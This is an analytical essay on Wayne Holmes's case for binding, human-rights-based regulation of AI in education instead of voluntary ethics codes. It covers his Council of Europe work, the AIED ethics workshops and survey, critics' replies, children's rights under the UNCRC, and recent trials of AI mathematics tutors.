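# Wayne Holmes's argument for human rights rather than voluntary ethics as the basis for AI in education

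## Who Wayne Holmes is and what the argument says

Wayne Holmes is Professor of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education at University College London (UCL). He studies what happens when schools and universities adopt AI. His main policy argument is that codes of ethics, which companies and schools can ignore, are too weak to protect pupils, and that governments should protect them through laws based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He has made this case alone and with co-authors, much of it in work for the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights.

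### From the Open University to the Council of Europe

Holmes wrote a doctorate on technology in education, and one of his early AI projects gave children feedback while they learned fractions on a computer. He described the project in 2024 to Jen Ross of the University of Edinburgh in *In Conversation with Jen Ross and Wayne Holmes*, a recording for Britain's National Centre for Research Methods (NCRM). He would stand behind a child, and when a teacher would have said something, the computer would give much the same message. He found that very exciting, but over the decade after the project he grew more critical of how schools were using such tools and what companies were promising.

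By 2018 he was a lecturer at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, where he led a research group called openAIED. The group ran a workshop on ethics at that year's international conference on AI in education. Participants discussed biased models of students, algorithms that nobody could inspect, and software that recommends college courses. In *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in education*, an article for the university's news site, Holmes complained that the field worked in "a moral vacuum", with almost no research, guidelines, policies or regulations on its particular ethical problems. He treated missing guidelines and missing regulations as the same kind of gap, a position he later changed by separating the two.

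He was also already unhappy with how people discussed the ethics of AI in education. In a July 2019 interview, Whizz Education's *The unintended consequences of AI in Education*, he said that they considered only data security and privacy, and ignored how the software teaches. He gave the example of personalised learning, where a tutoring program may find each pupil a more efficient route, but every route still leads to the same examination and nobody has asked the pupils what they want to work towards.

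Holmes then moved to UCL as an associate professor and later became a full professor. He co-wrote guidance for policy-makers in 2021 and guidance on generative AI in 2023 for UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture. He also shares a UNESCO Chair in the ethics of AI and education with Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University. Holmes holds the chair at IRCAI, a Slovenian research centre. The chair was a year old in May 2026, according to IRCAI's notice *Celebration of the 1st Anniversary of the UNESCO Chair* (2026).

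Holmes's most relevant work here is for the Council of Europe, which set up an expert group on AI and education in 2021. The British Educational Research Association's profile *Wayne Holmes, Dr* names him as the group's leader. This work led to two joint publications. Holmes and Persson wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2022) with Irene-Angelica Chounta, Barbara Wasson and Vania Dimitrova, and it examines the field from the standpoint of human rights. *Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Education* (Havinga, Holmes and Persson, 2024) makes a step-by-step case for a new legal instrument. Both texts give their authors' opinions, which are not necessarily the Council of Europe's official policy. Since January 2026, a separate committee of 15 government-appointed members has been responsible for the proposal for that instrument (Council of Europe, *First Meeting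 of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education*, 2026).

### What AI in education covers

Researchers have built AI for teaching since the 1980s, in a field called artificial intelligence in education (AIED), although public discussion since late 2022 has mostly been about ChatGPT and similar programs. Holmes and his co-authors use a broader term, AI&ED, for every connection between AI and education. It covers both learning with AI and learning about AI, including how AI may affect people's jobs and privacy. Havinga and colleagues count at least 25 categories of AIED, and generative AI is only one of them.

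One use of AI in education is adaptive tutoring, which adjusts lessons to each pupil. A pupil who gets two fraction problems wrong receives a hint and an easier exercise, while a classmate who gets them right moves on to something harder. Another is exam monitoring, or e-proctoring, in which software watches students through their webcams as they sit an examination at home and flags movements that suggest cheating. A third is the chatbot, which answers messages in ordinary language, so a new student can ask at midnight where the next morning's class is. A mistake by monitoring software can make a wrongly flagged student fail the examination, which is much more serious than the ten minutes wasted when a chatbot gives the wrong room number.

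### Voluntary ethics, soft law and hard law

Voluntary ethics means principles, codes and guidelines that developers or schools may adopt, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Holmes and colleagues cite a 2019 count of 84 published sets of ethical principles for AI, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. If a company that sells a tutoring system publishes a promise to treat all pupils fairly and doesn't keep it, parents can complain and newspapers can embarrass the company, but the promise by itself gives a court nothing to enforce.

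Soft law is official guidance that, unlike a company's code, comes from a government or an international body, but it is not legally binding as hard law is. The Council of Europe produces both. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a recommendation on teaching people about AI, addressed to the governments of its 46 member states, which are free to disregard it. The recommendation builds on the organisation's Framework Convention on AI, which *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response* (Cuomo, 2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. In the Council of Europe's work on education, the recurring phrase "legal instrument" can mean either a treaty that binds the states that join it or a recommendation.

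Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to look responsible and ward off regulation. Harcourt (2026) notes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that the term is modelled on "greenwashing". The accusation arose from the suspicion that companies were using ethics guidelines to avoid regulation, according to AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us*, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger is the best-known person to have made it. Holmes and colleagues take their definition from a 2020 paper by Elettra Bietti.

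### Three values, and what makes something a right

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and larger. It was founded in 1949, and its member states have about 675 million inhabitants, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, a workshop page for the AIED 2025 conference. Its purpose is to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Holmes and his co-authors apply all three to schools.

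Human rights are basic rights and freedoms that belong to every person from birth until death. Democracy here means that the public has a say in how schools teach and which systems they use. Havinga and colleagues object that most AI products reach classrooms without any democratic process. The rule of law means that public authorities, including state schools, must act within known laws and answer to courts. Under the rule of law, Holmes and colleagues ask whether a school may make an AI system compulsory when the child or the parents do not want it.

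A human right and an ethical principle can use the same words, but they differ in who is bound by them and what happens when they are breached. If a school wants to film its pupils to measure their attention, a principle such as "respect privacy" gives the head teacher something to weigh against the hoped-for benefits. A right to privacy belongs to each pupil, and the state, in the first place, has a duty to uphold it. If the school breaches that right, the pupil can in principle obtain a remedy, such as a court order to stop the filming.

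Some intrusions can still be lawful. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* says that human rights law does not simply forbid facial recognition, for example, but requires any interference with people's privacy to have a basis in law and be necessary for a legitimate purpose. So those who want to film a pupil must justify it, rather than the pupil having to prove that filming is a bad idea.

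In practice, remedies are often hard to get. Children have rights under the European Convention and further rights under the 1989 United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC). Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that international enforcement of the UNCRC is weak and that countries have written it into their own law unevenly.

### The argument in four premises

The numbered steps below are a reconstruction of Holmes's argument from texts he wrote alone and texts he co-wrote. Neither the wording nor the order is his.

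1. AI in education puts important interests of children at risk, while its benefits are unproven.
2. Voluntary ethics does not bind those who create the risk, and it can serve them as cover.
3. Human rights name the interests at stake and already bind states.
4. Existing general law does not deal adequately with education.

Therefore education needs its own binding law, built on rights.

Holmes himself asserts both halves of premise 1. In *AI, education, and children's rights*, Holmes (2025) wrote that there is little evidence that AI systems in education are effective or safe, and growing evidence of risks to children's dignity, autonomy, voice and privacy. He also wrote that a teacher's misjudgement affects a class of 30 or 40, while a single AI system can affect many thousands of children.

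Havinga and two colleagues add that children are a special case because they are still developing, so a harm may last for life. Most children also have to attend school, so they cannot simply stop using a product the school has chosen. The researchers compare educational software with medicine. Drugs go through staged trials for safety and effectiveness before doctors may prescribe them. Educational AI is also meant to change its user, by acting on a child's developing mind, yet almost none of it goes through comparable testing, and teachers have to rely on anecdotes and marketing.

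"Unproven" here means that there is, in a phrase Holmes repeated to Ross, "no independent evidence at scale" for the effectiveness, safety or positive impact of these tools in classrooms. He accepts that researchers have carried out hundreds or even thousands of studies, but objects that most were small and that the people who ran them had usually built the tool or worked for a company. In a typical study, students take a test, use the tool and take a test again, sometimes alongside a control group. This may show a rise in scores, but not how the tool affected students' mental health, their ability to make their own choices, or their relationship with the teacher. In joint work on generative AI, Holmes and Zhghenti also question whether the promised results, such as personalised learning and time saved for teachers, are worth having even where they occur. These criticisms do not amount to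 a claim that the tools do not work, which would be much stronger and would need its own evidence.

Premise 2 contains two complaints, and either could be true without the other. A code of ethics may fail even when the company behind it is sincere, because nobody can enforce it. Havinga and colleagues make this complaint about self-regulation, which they say lacks an enforcement process, accountability and a clear responsibility to society. A code may also do harm when the company is insincere, by persuading governments that law is unnecessary. This charge, known as ethics washing, appears in the 2022 joint report. In the 2025 article Holmes makes a different criticism, that talk of ethics in education is "simplistic" and is usually limited to bias. He had told Ross that people even use bias to argue for more AI, when they justify automated marking by saying that teachers are biased.

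Premise 3 introduces human rights as an alternative to lists of principles. Whoever writes a code of ethics decides which values go into it, but governments have already agreed on a list of children's rights in the UNCRC. It is the most widely ratified human rights treaty in the world and covers education, privacy, discrimination and economic exploitation, among other things. But such treaties place duties on states, and software companies are not parties to them. A child's right to privacy therefore has force against the maker of a tutoring system only if a state passes a law that the company must obey.

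Premise 4 answers the objection that European states already have such laws, namely the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, and the EU's AI Act, which sets rules according to how risky a system is. Havinga and colleagues accept that existing law is meant to address general problems such as privacy and bias. They object that it rarely takes account of childhood or education, and that no regulation deals with questions specific to teaching, such as whether a product merely automates poor teaching methods. The AI Act restricts some practices, including emotion detection, but with many exceptions, and it applies in only some of the Council of Europe's member states. Children who are harmed also lack a consistent way to complain or obtain redress, although having one is supposed to be part of what distinguishes a right from a principle. A 2023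 Council of Europe paper for education ministers made a similar point, that neither the AI Act nor the organisation's own Framework Convention, then still in preparation, addressed the specific concerns that AI raises in education.

In the European Commission's *Generative AI in education needs media literacy and critical thinking* (2026), a summary of an interview, Holmes asks schools to consider whether, when and on what terms to use generative AI, and to slow down while research catches up. The argument's conclusion does not call for a ban on AI in schools. The texts differ in how firmly they call for binding law. Holmes's 2025 article calls for "rights-based regulation", while the 2024 study calls for a legal instrument, which could be a recommendation. The Council of Europe's *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education*, a policy brief on that study, is the clearest,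 concluding that a binding international framework would be the most effective option. Premise 2 requires the word "binding" in the reconstruction, because governments could ignore a recommendation much as companies can ignore a code of ethics.

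## Why Holmes thinks voluntary ethics is not enough

From 2018 to 2021, Holmes and his colleagues asked AIED researchers to agree on ethical guidelines for their own field. He later criticised this voluntary approach, and the doubts behind premise 2 appeared gradually in his published work.

### The workshops of 2018 and 2019

The Open University's 2018 workshop was called "ETHICS in AIED: Who Cares?" In the abstract, the organisers asked what happens when biased algorithms wrongly hold back a child's progress at school. They invited Beverly Woolf, a prominent AIED researcher, to open the discussion, and hoped to finish with a core list of ethical questions for the field.

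A second workshop followed in Chicago in June 2019. In its announcement, The Open University's *ETHICS in AIED* (2019), the organisers repeated the charge of a "moral vacuum", but described the existing research as "little" instead of the previous year's "virtually no research". This time they wanted to propose an ethics policy to the International AIED Society, the field's academic association. In his interview with Whizz Education the following month, Holmes pointed out that the EU had just published ethical guidelines for AI, which were also voluntary, and wondered why nobody had done the same for education.

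Holmes, Iniesto and colleagues (2019), who organised a third workshop in Delft that September, wrote in *ETHICS in AIED* that AIED researchers followed their universities' research rules but that the field had no fully developed moral basis of its own. They also wrote that it is not enough to ask who owns pupils' data or whether an algorithm is biased, because many of the field's assumptions about teaching are in dispute.

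Holmes's 2019 book with Maya Bialik and Charles Fadel, *Artificial Intelligence in Education*, has a similar outlook. The three offer a choice between joining in "productive dialogue" and leaving the future of AI in education to computer scientists and big technology companies. Holmes and colleagues later quoted this passage in the 2022 Council of Europe report.

The workshop organisers set out to write a policy for an academic society, which has no authority over companies that sell software to schools.

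### The 2021 survey

Few people came to the workshops, which disappointed the organisers. Holmes, Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues therefore wrote to 60 leading AIED researchers and reported the replies in *Ethics of AI in Education* (2021). They chose most of the 60 for their citations or reputation, and added some younger researchers who had already distinguished themselves, for example by winning a best-paper award. After up to three reminders, 17 people completed the questionnaire. It had ten open questions, the last for any other comments.

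The first question was whether AIED researchers pay too little attention to ethics. Only one person flatly disagreed, and was thinking of the university boards that approve research projects. Four were undecided or agreed only up to a point. Nine people named data when asked for the most important ethical issues. Far fewer raised anything specific to education, even though one question said that the ethics of education "are often ignored" and asked for examples. Mutlu Cukurova of UCL did, complaining that people often regard AI built around a teaching method as good whether or not the method is appropriate.

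Several respondents doubted their own competence in ethics. When asked how to teach ethics to students, Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University replied that "very few of us are trained in ethics!" Respondents were also asked whether the field's main journal should require an ethics statement with every article. Of the sixteen who answered, only two objected, mainly because the field had not yet defined its ethics well enough. Janice Gobert of Rutgers University supported the idea but did not know how to stop it becoming a box-ticking exercise, and Erin Walker of the University of Pittsburgh thought it would be hard to enforce. A journal can at least refuse to publish an article, which is more power than the writers of a voluntary code have over a company.

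Ben du Boulay of the University of Sussex pointed out that a university researcher needs ethical approval to try out a tutoring system on pupils, but nobody needs approval to use the same system in normal lessons.

AI in education has had a set of guidelines since 2000, when Aiken and Epstein proposed that it should not diminish a student in any fundamental dimension of being human, whether ethical, aesthetic, social, intellectual or physical, and should strengthen the student in at least one. They also listed ten detailed principles, including that systems should not attempt to replace the teacher. Holmes and his co-authors report that the AIED community never widely adopted them. This is good evidence that a code can fail without anyone acting in bad faith, but weaker evidence about codes that people do adopt, because few people tried this one.

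Holmes and colleagues then sketched their own framework, which they called a "strawman". It has three overlapping circles, for the ethics of data, computation and education. Data and computation overlap in the general ethics of data in AI, which many people have studied. Data and education overlap in questions such as who may see a pupil's records, which researchers have also studied. Computation and education overlap in the ethics of algorithms that make teaching decisions, which Holmes and colleagues considered the least developed area. They put a question mark where all three circles meet, for problems that nobody has identified yet.

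They next wanted a code of practice that researchers could act on, so that AIED would be "ethical by design and not just by intention". They did not ask for legislation. They warned that such a code might stifle innovation, and that it might lead to ethics washing or accusations of it. They added that failing to innovate also does ethical harm, which people must weigh against the possible benefits to learners. Holmes and his fellow organisers had made the same point in Delft. It is hard to reconcile with his later advice to slow down, since pupils also lose something when they go without a useful tool while research catches up.

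The survey is a narrow base for conclusions about a whole field. Seventeen people replied, 28 per cent of those invited, and they probably care more about ethics than those who ignored three reminders. Seven of the paper's eleven authors were also respondents, so they were partly interpreting their own answers. All 17 respondents worked at universities, so their replies can show what some leading academics thought about ethics, but not how companies behave.

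### A voluntary scheme for schools

Also in 2021, the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, a separate group in Britain, published a practical code for people who buy AI for schools. Sir Anthony Seldon, Priya Lakhani and Rose Luckin had conceived the institute in 2018, and Lord Tim Clement-Jones chaired it. Four companies (McGraw Hill, Microsoft, Nord Anglia Education and Pearson) and a grant from the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation funded its work. The staff interviewed experts, held eight round tables (three for young people), and brought together more than 200 specialists at an online summit.

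The Institute for Ethical AI in Education produced *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, a checklist with nine objectives and 33 criteria. Under the framework, a school should decide what educational goal a product serves before buying it. The school should also insist that the supplier explain how the product achieves that goal and what the designers did about bias, and confirm that the product does not encourage addiction. After buying the product, the school should monitor whether it is working. The Institute urged all suppliers to meet the requirements by September 2021, and it expected those that could not provide the information to lose sales quickly.

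The scheme had more force than a company's promise to behave well because suppliers could lose sales, but it depended on schools to impose that penalty. Holmes and colleagues observed in 2022 that few teachers have the training to assess what AI developers tell them. The checklist also has no step for an independent body to verify a supplier's answers. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education left accreditation and quality marks for others to develop, and it closed after two and a half years, as its founders had planned.

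Nord Anglia, which then ran 73 schools in 30 countries, pledged in the same document to put the framework "at the heart" of its decisions about buying educational technology. This is the document's only commitment to adopt the framework, and it came from one of the funders. Because the pledge was made on publication, it does not show what the schools went on to buy.

Another funder, McGraw Hill, used its page in the document to promote its products, including e-proctoring. The framework's checklist contains awkward questions for the companies that paid for it, but it does not rule out e-proctoring, because it permits surveillance if the buyer can clearly justify how it benefits learners. Two years later, in *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2023), Holmes called e-proctoring "probably one of the clearest examples" of using AI to automate poor teaching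 practice. A company could therefore sincerely support the framework and still sell a product that Holmes thinks schools should avoid.

In *Global summit on the ethics of AI in education*, sjgknight (2020), an invited speaker at the Institute's summit, argued that sets of principles are useful but that people also need practice reasoning about cases where rights conflict. The speaker described a student who refused to use a large technology company's services, partly because of the company's military work. Privacy rules do not settle whether that student should have to use the services. The speaker added that looking at rights in isolation encourages people to ask only what they are allowed to do. This criticism applies to law as much as to voluntary codes, so it is also a problem for the remedy Holmes prefers.

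### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

In their 2022 report for the Council of Europe, Holmes and colleagues expressed more suspicion of companies than the survey paper had. They noted that leading companies had been accused of removing ethics researchers from their teams, and cited the view that teaching codes of conduct to computing students will not cure the social harms of computing. They also contrasted education with health care, which has long-established ethical codes for the treatment of human subjects. Schools in Europe have to assess the risks to pupils' data, but they can use an AI system with children without assessing any other ethical risk.

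Holmes and his co-authors called for robust ethical guidelines in the same paragraph in which they quoted the legal scholar Elettra Bietti on ethics washing. The two positions are compatible if someone other than the companies writes and supervises the guidelines, and they lean towards that arrangement in the report. They quoted an earlier Council of Europe recommendation that the organisation oversee how ethical guidelines are applied to AI in education, and wrote that developers "should be obliged" to align their systems with the best interests of learners. In the survey paper, by contrast, the researchers were going to write an ethical code for themselves.

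The quotation gives only half of Bietti's argument. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) also warns that critics of the technology companies, having seen them set up ethics boards to avoid regulation, had mistakenly begun to think of ethics as only such boards and schemes. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing" and traces it to three misunderstandings of moral philosophy: that it is a public relations exercise, that it is a rival to political organising, or that it is an ivory-tower pursuit with no practical use.

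Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way to work out which policies are better, and it doesn't commit anyone to self-regulation. Suppose a government is deciding whether to ban software that reads pupils' emotions from their faces. Officials need to judge what the software does to a child's dignity and whether any benefit could justify it, which is ethical reasoning even if the outcome is a law. Harcourt adds that people who criticise AI can lose sight of their own responsibility for the values it embodies. So Bietti's paper supports the complaint that companies use ethics to fend off regulation, but it doesn't support replacing ethics with law.

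The available evidence on whether voluntary commitments change what education companies do is indirect. In his 2023 report for Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, Holmes cited a 2022 study in which Human Rights Watch found that 89 per cent of 164 educational technology products appeared to use data in ways that risked or infringed children's rights. The figure is alarming, but it does not separate companies that had signed a code from those that had not, nor does it show that law works better. In *AI, education, and children's rights*, Holmes concedes that existing data protection laws are weakly enforced.

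A more recent study covering over 50 countries by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, found that generative AI was already shaping how students learn, often without clear rules or safeguards. The European teachers' union body ETUCE summarises the study in *Risks of AI in education currently outweigh the benefits*. The finding is evidence that rules are often missing, but it doesn't show that companies break their promises.

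A direct test of premise 2 would compare companies that signed a code with similar companies that did not, or the same companies before and after signing. Even without such a test, the complaint that voluntary codes lack enforcement holds, because it follows from the meaning of "voluntary". The complaint that companies use codes as cover has weaker support in education, because Holmes and his co-authors take it from criticism of technology companies in general.

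### Replies from AIED researchers

Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University, who answered the 2021 survey and co-wrote the paper, objected to the idea that his field neglects ethics. He wrote that many people joined it because they wanted to improve education, especially for students who most need free public schooling. He described pursuing that goal as "doing ethics", which he thought goes beyond researching ethics, though he agreed that the field could do more.

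In the paper, Holmes and colleagues reply that good intentions are not enough, and they distinguish "doing ethical things" from "doing things ethically". A team might, for example, get consent from every student and keep the data secure, yet still build exam surveillance that nobody should use. Koedinger's point counts against the phrase "moral vacuum", since helping poorer children learn mathematics is a moral aim. But it does not count against premise 2, because if a company buys the tutoring system from its inventors, the inventors' motives place no duty on the company.

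Du Boulay replied directly to Holmes at greater length in 2023. Holmes and Judy Kay of the University of Sydney had chaired a panel at the AIED conference in Durham in July 2022, and Holmes wrote a deliberate provocation for it. In that text, in AIED 2022's *The Coming of Age of AIED*, he mentioned as many as 30 AIED companies with multi-million-dollar funding. He also listed criticisms that AIED perpetuates poor teaching, turns pupils' activity into data and brings surveillance into classrooms. He asked whether researchers should carry on regardless or take up questions of ethics, human rights and social justice.

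In *Pedagogy, Cognition, Human Rights, and Social Justice*, du Boulay objects that this confuses "AIED", his term for the academic community, with "aied", his term for all applications of AI in education, including commercial products. He accepts that there are legitimate concerns about how companies collect data and monitor pupils, and possibly about how their products teach. But he denies that the academics are to blame, and calls the suggestion that they championed poor teaching "just wrong". He cites decades of research on different teaching strategies, and more recent work on ethics and human rights, as evidence that the supposedly new agenda was already under way.

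Du Boulay is right that the faults of a commercial product are not evidence against uninvolved researchers. Even the survey paper said that there was no known case of deliberately unethical AIED work. But his distinction between companies and researchers supports Holmes's case for law. Du Boulay writes that the AIED society is small and "in a weak position to regulate this market". If so, the ethics policy that the 2019 workshops wanted from that society could not have protected pupils from companies outside it. He adds that even governments find AI difficult to regulate in other areas, so legislation may also fail where codes have failed.

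### Whether Holmes rejects ethics

Holmes continued to recommend ethics after he began working on law. In the 2023 report for Education International, he calls ethics "essential for responsible AI innovation in education". His first recommendation is ethics by design, in which developers consider matters such as privacy, bias and human control from the start. He also asks teachers and their unions to press for regulation. In November 2023 he gave a talk at the University of Oxford, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2023). According to the abstract, he would look at AI from a human rights perspective and propose an ethics by design approach, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

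Ethics by design still faces the difficulty in premise 2, because it is as voluntary as any ethics code unless a law or a buyer requires it. A developer who builds privacy into a product from the start will probably make a better product than one who adds it later, but a competitor can skip the work and may be able to charge less.

Holmes also writes voluntary guidance, including the two UNESCO documents he co-wrote, which governments are free to ignore. In his May 2026 interview with the European Commission, he was still recommending more guidance and "practical frameworks" to help schools decide when not to use generative AI.

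Holmes does not directly contrast ethics with human rights in any of these texts. He comes closest in *AI, education, and children's rights*, where he criticises simplistic ethics and later calls for rights-based regulation. Even there, the aims of the regulation include making sure that AI systems are ethical and that they respect children's rights. He objects to shallow ethics and to leaving ethics to the goodwill of companies, and he wants law in addition to ethics.

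On this reading, premise 2 is only that voluntary codes are insufficient on their own, which Koedinger and du Boulay could accept without giving up their defence of the field. But then Holmes cannot treat every weakness of a voluntary code as an argument for legislation. Some weaknesses, such as the lack of independent checks in the Institute's framework, might be fixed voluntarily, so he needs to explain what rights and binding law would add.

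## What human rights would require of AI in schools

The 2022 report by Holmes and his co-authors for the Council of Europe was their first detailed account of what human rights would add. They found little writing that dealt with AI, education and human rights together, so they adapted a general guide, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, which Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) had written at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

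### From the Turing primer to the rights of the child

Leslie and colleagues wrote their primer to explain a Council of Europe study on whether AI needed a new legal framework. They set out nine principles and matched them with rights for individuals and duties for states. Under human dignity, for example, people may refuse to deal with an AI system when it could harm their dignity, and states should reserve for humans any task that could violate dignity if a machine did it. The primer is not specifically about education, so Holmes and colleagues took the main rights in turn and asked what each would mean for a pupil.

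Some of these rights don't exist yet. Leslie and colleagues explain that a right on their list may come from existing law, clarify it or be entirely new. Holmes and colleagues note that the law already lets people contest automated decisions, but that families have no consistent way to opt out of profiling at school. Premise 3, that human rights already bind states, is true of the right to privacy, but a pupil's right to refuse an AI system is still partly a proposal.

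In *AI, education, and children's rights*, Holmes makes the case again, basing it on the UNCRC, a treaty that states have already accepted. Most of the demands are the same as in 2022. He credits many of the ideas to discussions with colleagues at the Council of Europe.

### What each right demands

Holmes reads the right to education (articles 28 and 29) as a right to a good education. A government that gives children software therefore meets its duty only if the software teaches well. He also wants to know how years of using such systems affect children's development, for example whether talking to voice-operated tools changes how they speak to other people.

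The right to non-discrimination (article 2) requires AI systems to be fair from design to classroom use. Holmes and colleagues give the example of translation software that turns gender-neutral words into masculine ones. They also worry about software that infers a disability from a pupil's behaviour without a qualified diagnosis. Such software might bring a child useful support, but the label may also be a first step towards exclusion. Holmes adds that the digital divide could reverse, with rich children taught by people and poor children by machines.

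The right to dignity leads to the most restrictive demand. Holmes and colleagues say that human teachers should keep responsibility for teaching, assessment and accreditation unless someone can show that handing them to an AI system does not risk violating children's dignity. Holmes repeats this in 2025 and adds that teachers must remain central even if this is shown, because AI systems lack empathy and intuition and may reduce children to "data points". Neither text explains how anyone could show it. The rule also covers both a computer that marks a multiple-choice spelling quiz, which hardly degrades anyone, and one that decides alone whether a pupil must repeat a year, which might. Holmes cites article 28, but its reference to dignity is about school discipline, so he is extending the treaty to cover marking.

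Holmes derives a right to autonomy from the UNCRC as a whole, particularly article 12, though no single article grants one. He objects to software that dictates what, when and how a child learns. Holmes and colleagues also argue that no AI system should make a significant decision about a pupil by itself. They point out that the British government and the International Baccalaureate used algorithms to grade students whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and later had to amend the results. Holmes answers the objection that teachers have always told children what to do by saying that teachers know their pupils, while AI systems decide on the basis of averages. This contrast is too simple, because an adaptive tutor also responds to each pupil's own answers, although it lacks personal information that a teacher may have, such as that a pupil's grandfather died last week.

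Article 12 gives children the right to be heard. Holmes wants schools to ask pupils for their views on AI and to weigh those views according to the pupils' age and maturity. The 2022 report also claims that children have an "inviolable right" to make significant decisions about their own education, which the treaty does not grant. Both texts warn that schools may trust data over children. For example, a teacher may believe a program's report that a girl was not paying attention, even if she says she was thinking.

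Under the right to privacy (article 16), Holmes asks schools to protect children's data and use it ethically. A teacher also watches pupils closely, but Holmes and colleagues point out that a teacher's observations are personal and soon fade. A company may store a pupil's data for years, share it, and use it to compare hundreds of thousands of children. People who suspect they are being watched may change how they behave, so surveillance can also affect a pupil's freedom to speak.

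Finally, article 32 protects children from economic exploitation. Holmes argues that what pupils click, type and draw helps companies improve their products and sell them to more schools, so the children are "working as unpaid labour". The comparison shows who profits, but it is the weakest of his legal claims. Pupils do the exercises to learn, and the company gets the data as a by-product. The 2022 report cites an argument that states should extend article 32 to commercial exploitation online, which suggests that the article's present scope is uncertain. The word "unpaid" also implies that payment would solve the problem. Holmes and colleagues had noted the European view that personal data is not a commodity, in which case paying the children would not help.

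### The argument from democracy

Holmes and colleagues also argue that AI may weaken schools' role in democracy. For-profit companies lead much of the development of AI for schools, but Holmes and colleagues want public bodies to lead an open discussion with teachers, parents and pupils. In 2022 they thought most specialist companies were still too small to dominate. In *Exploring the Ethics of Generative AI, Education, and Democracy*, Holmes and Zhgenti (2024) were more worried, because only the richest companies and countries can afford to build the most advanced models. Teachers can read a commercial publisher's textbook before the lesson, but they can't read in advance what a chatbot will tell 30 pupils.

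Their next concern is individualised learning. Holmes and Zhgenti follow the education theorist Gert Biesta, who holds that schools should help children join a society and think independently, as well as pass on knowledge. They say no AI system made for education seriously addresses either of the first two aims. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have also built AI for group work. The harm that individual tutoring does to democratic education presumably depends on how much of the day it takes up, but neither text estimates this.

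Early users of AI tutors mostly came from school systems in richer countries, so a model trained on their data may suit other children less well. Holmes and colleagues call the consequences "uncertain", and Holmes and Zhgenti write "we just do not know" about several possible harms. The democracy argument gives good reasons to investigate AI in schools, but little evidence of damage so far.

### A compulsory tutor

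Suppose a school makes an adaptive mathematics tutor compulsory for 12-year-olds and uses its scores to decide who joins the top set. A typical ethics checklist would cover bias, privacy and transparency. The tutor passes because the head teacher confirms that the hints also work for pupils who are still learning the language, that the company keeps the data secure, and that teachers can see why the program has set a pupil more fractions.

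One girl's parents still don't want a company to record all her answers. Under the rights in the 2022 report, they could refuse without putting her at a disadvantage, so she would learn the same mathematics with a teacher and could still join the top set. Holmes and colleagues add that a school can't rely on families' consent to process data when the tool is compulsory, because valid consent must be freely given. But the school might have another legal basis for processing the data, so the lack of consent would not by itself make the tutor unlawful.

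If a boy who was ill for a month scored just below the cut-off, he could ask for a human decision, and a teacher who knew about his illness could overrule the score. If the school would not reconsider, he would need a remedy, such as an independent body that could order a review. Pupils mostly lack such a remedy. Holmes and colleagues noted in 2022 that no court had yet decided whether schools must respect a refusal.

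Ethics guidelines can contain similar protections. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the European Commission's voluntary guidelines on trustworthy AI were already based on human rights and included mechanisms of redress. The school could write these protections into its own policy. But an enforceable right would let the families insist on them even if the head teacher changed her mind.

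Refusal also has a cost if the tutor works. The girl may learn less without it, however fairly the school treats her.

### Does AI tutoring work?

Several randomised trials have appeared since Holmes repeated in November 2025 that there was "no independent evidence at scale" for the benefits of AI in education. Researchers usually report the results of such trials in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In reviews, the average effect is roughly 0.3 SD for human tutoring and between 0.05 and 0.20 SD for older mathematics software.

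Those benchmarks come from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), whose own trial comes closest to meeting Holmes's standard. The trial ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose year groups in which pupils who were behind in mathematics would practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other year groups continued with their usual extra lessons, which often included software without conversational AI. Foundations and research councils helped fund the trial. Khan Academy supplied usage data and advice but no funding.

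Pupils in the chosen groups gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, but Oreopoulos and Low found that earlier research would predict a similar gain from Khan Academy without the AI. Pupils rarely used the tutor for help. In the second year, the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is independent evidence that the whole programme helped a little, but it can't show that the AI was responsible.

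A field experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same district did compare software with and without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that pupils with AI help progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more accurate on the questions they reached.

Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, tested its own company's product in Sierra Leone and found a larger effect. In its eight-week trial of 1,763 pupils in 12 schools, mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026). Pupils who were already strongest gained most. The trial is large, but it fails Holmes's test of independence, and the uneven gains are relevant to his concern about inequality.

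Google and the British company Eedi ran a smaller trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message that the AI drafted and approved 76.4 per cent with little or no change. The pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone. Oreopoulos and Low mention that the trial presented the tutor to pupils as human. Leslie and colleagues list a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system, so the trial raises a question about rights despite its good results and the human checks. Eedi's *Launched* announces a follow-up with 1,525 pupils, again with DeepMind.

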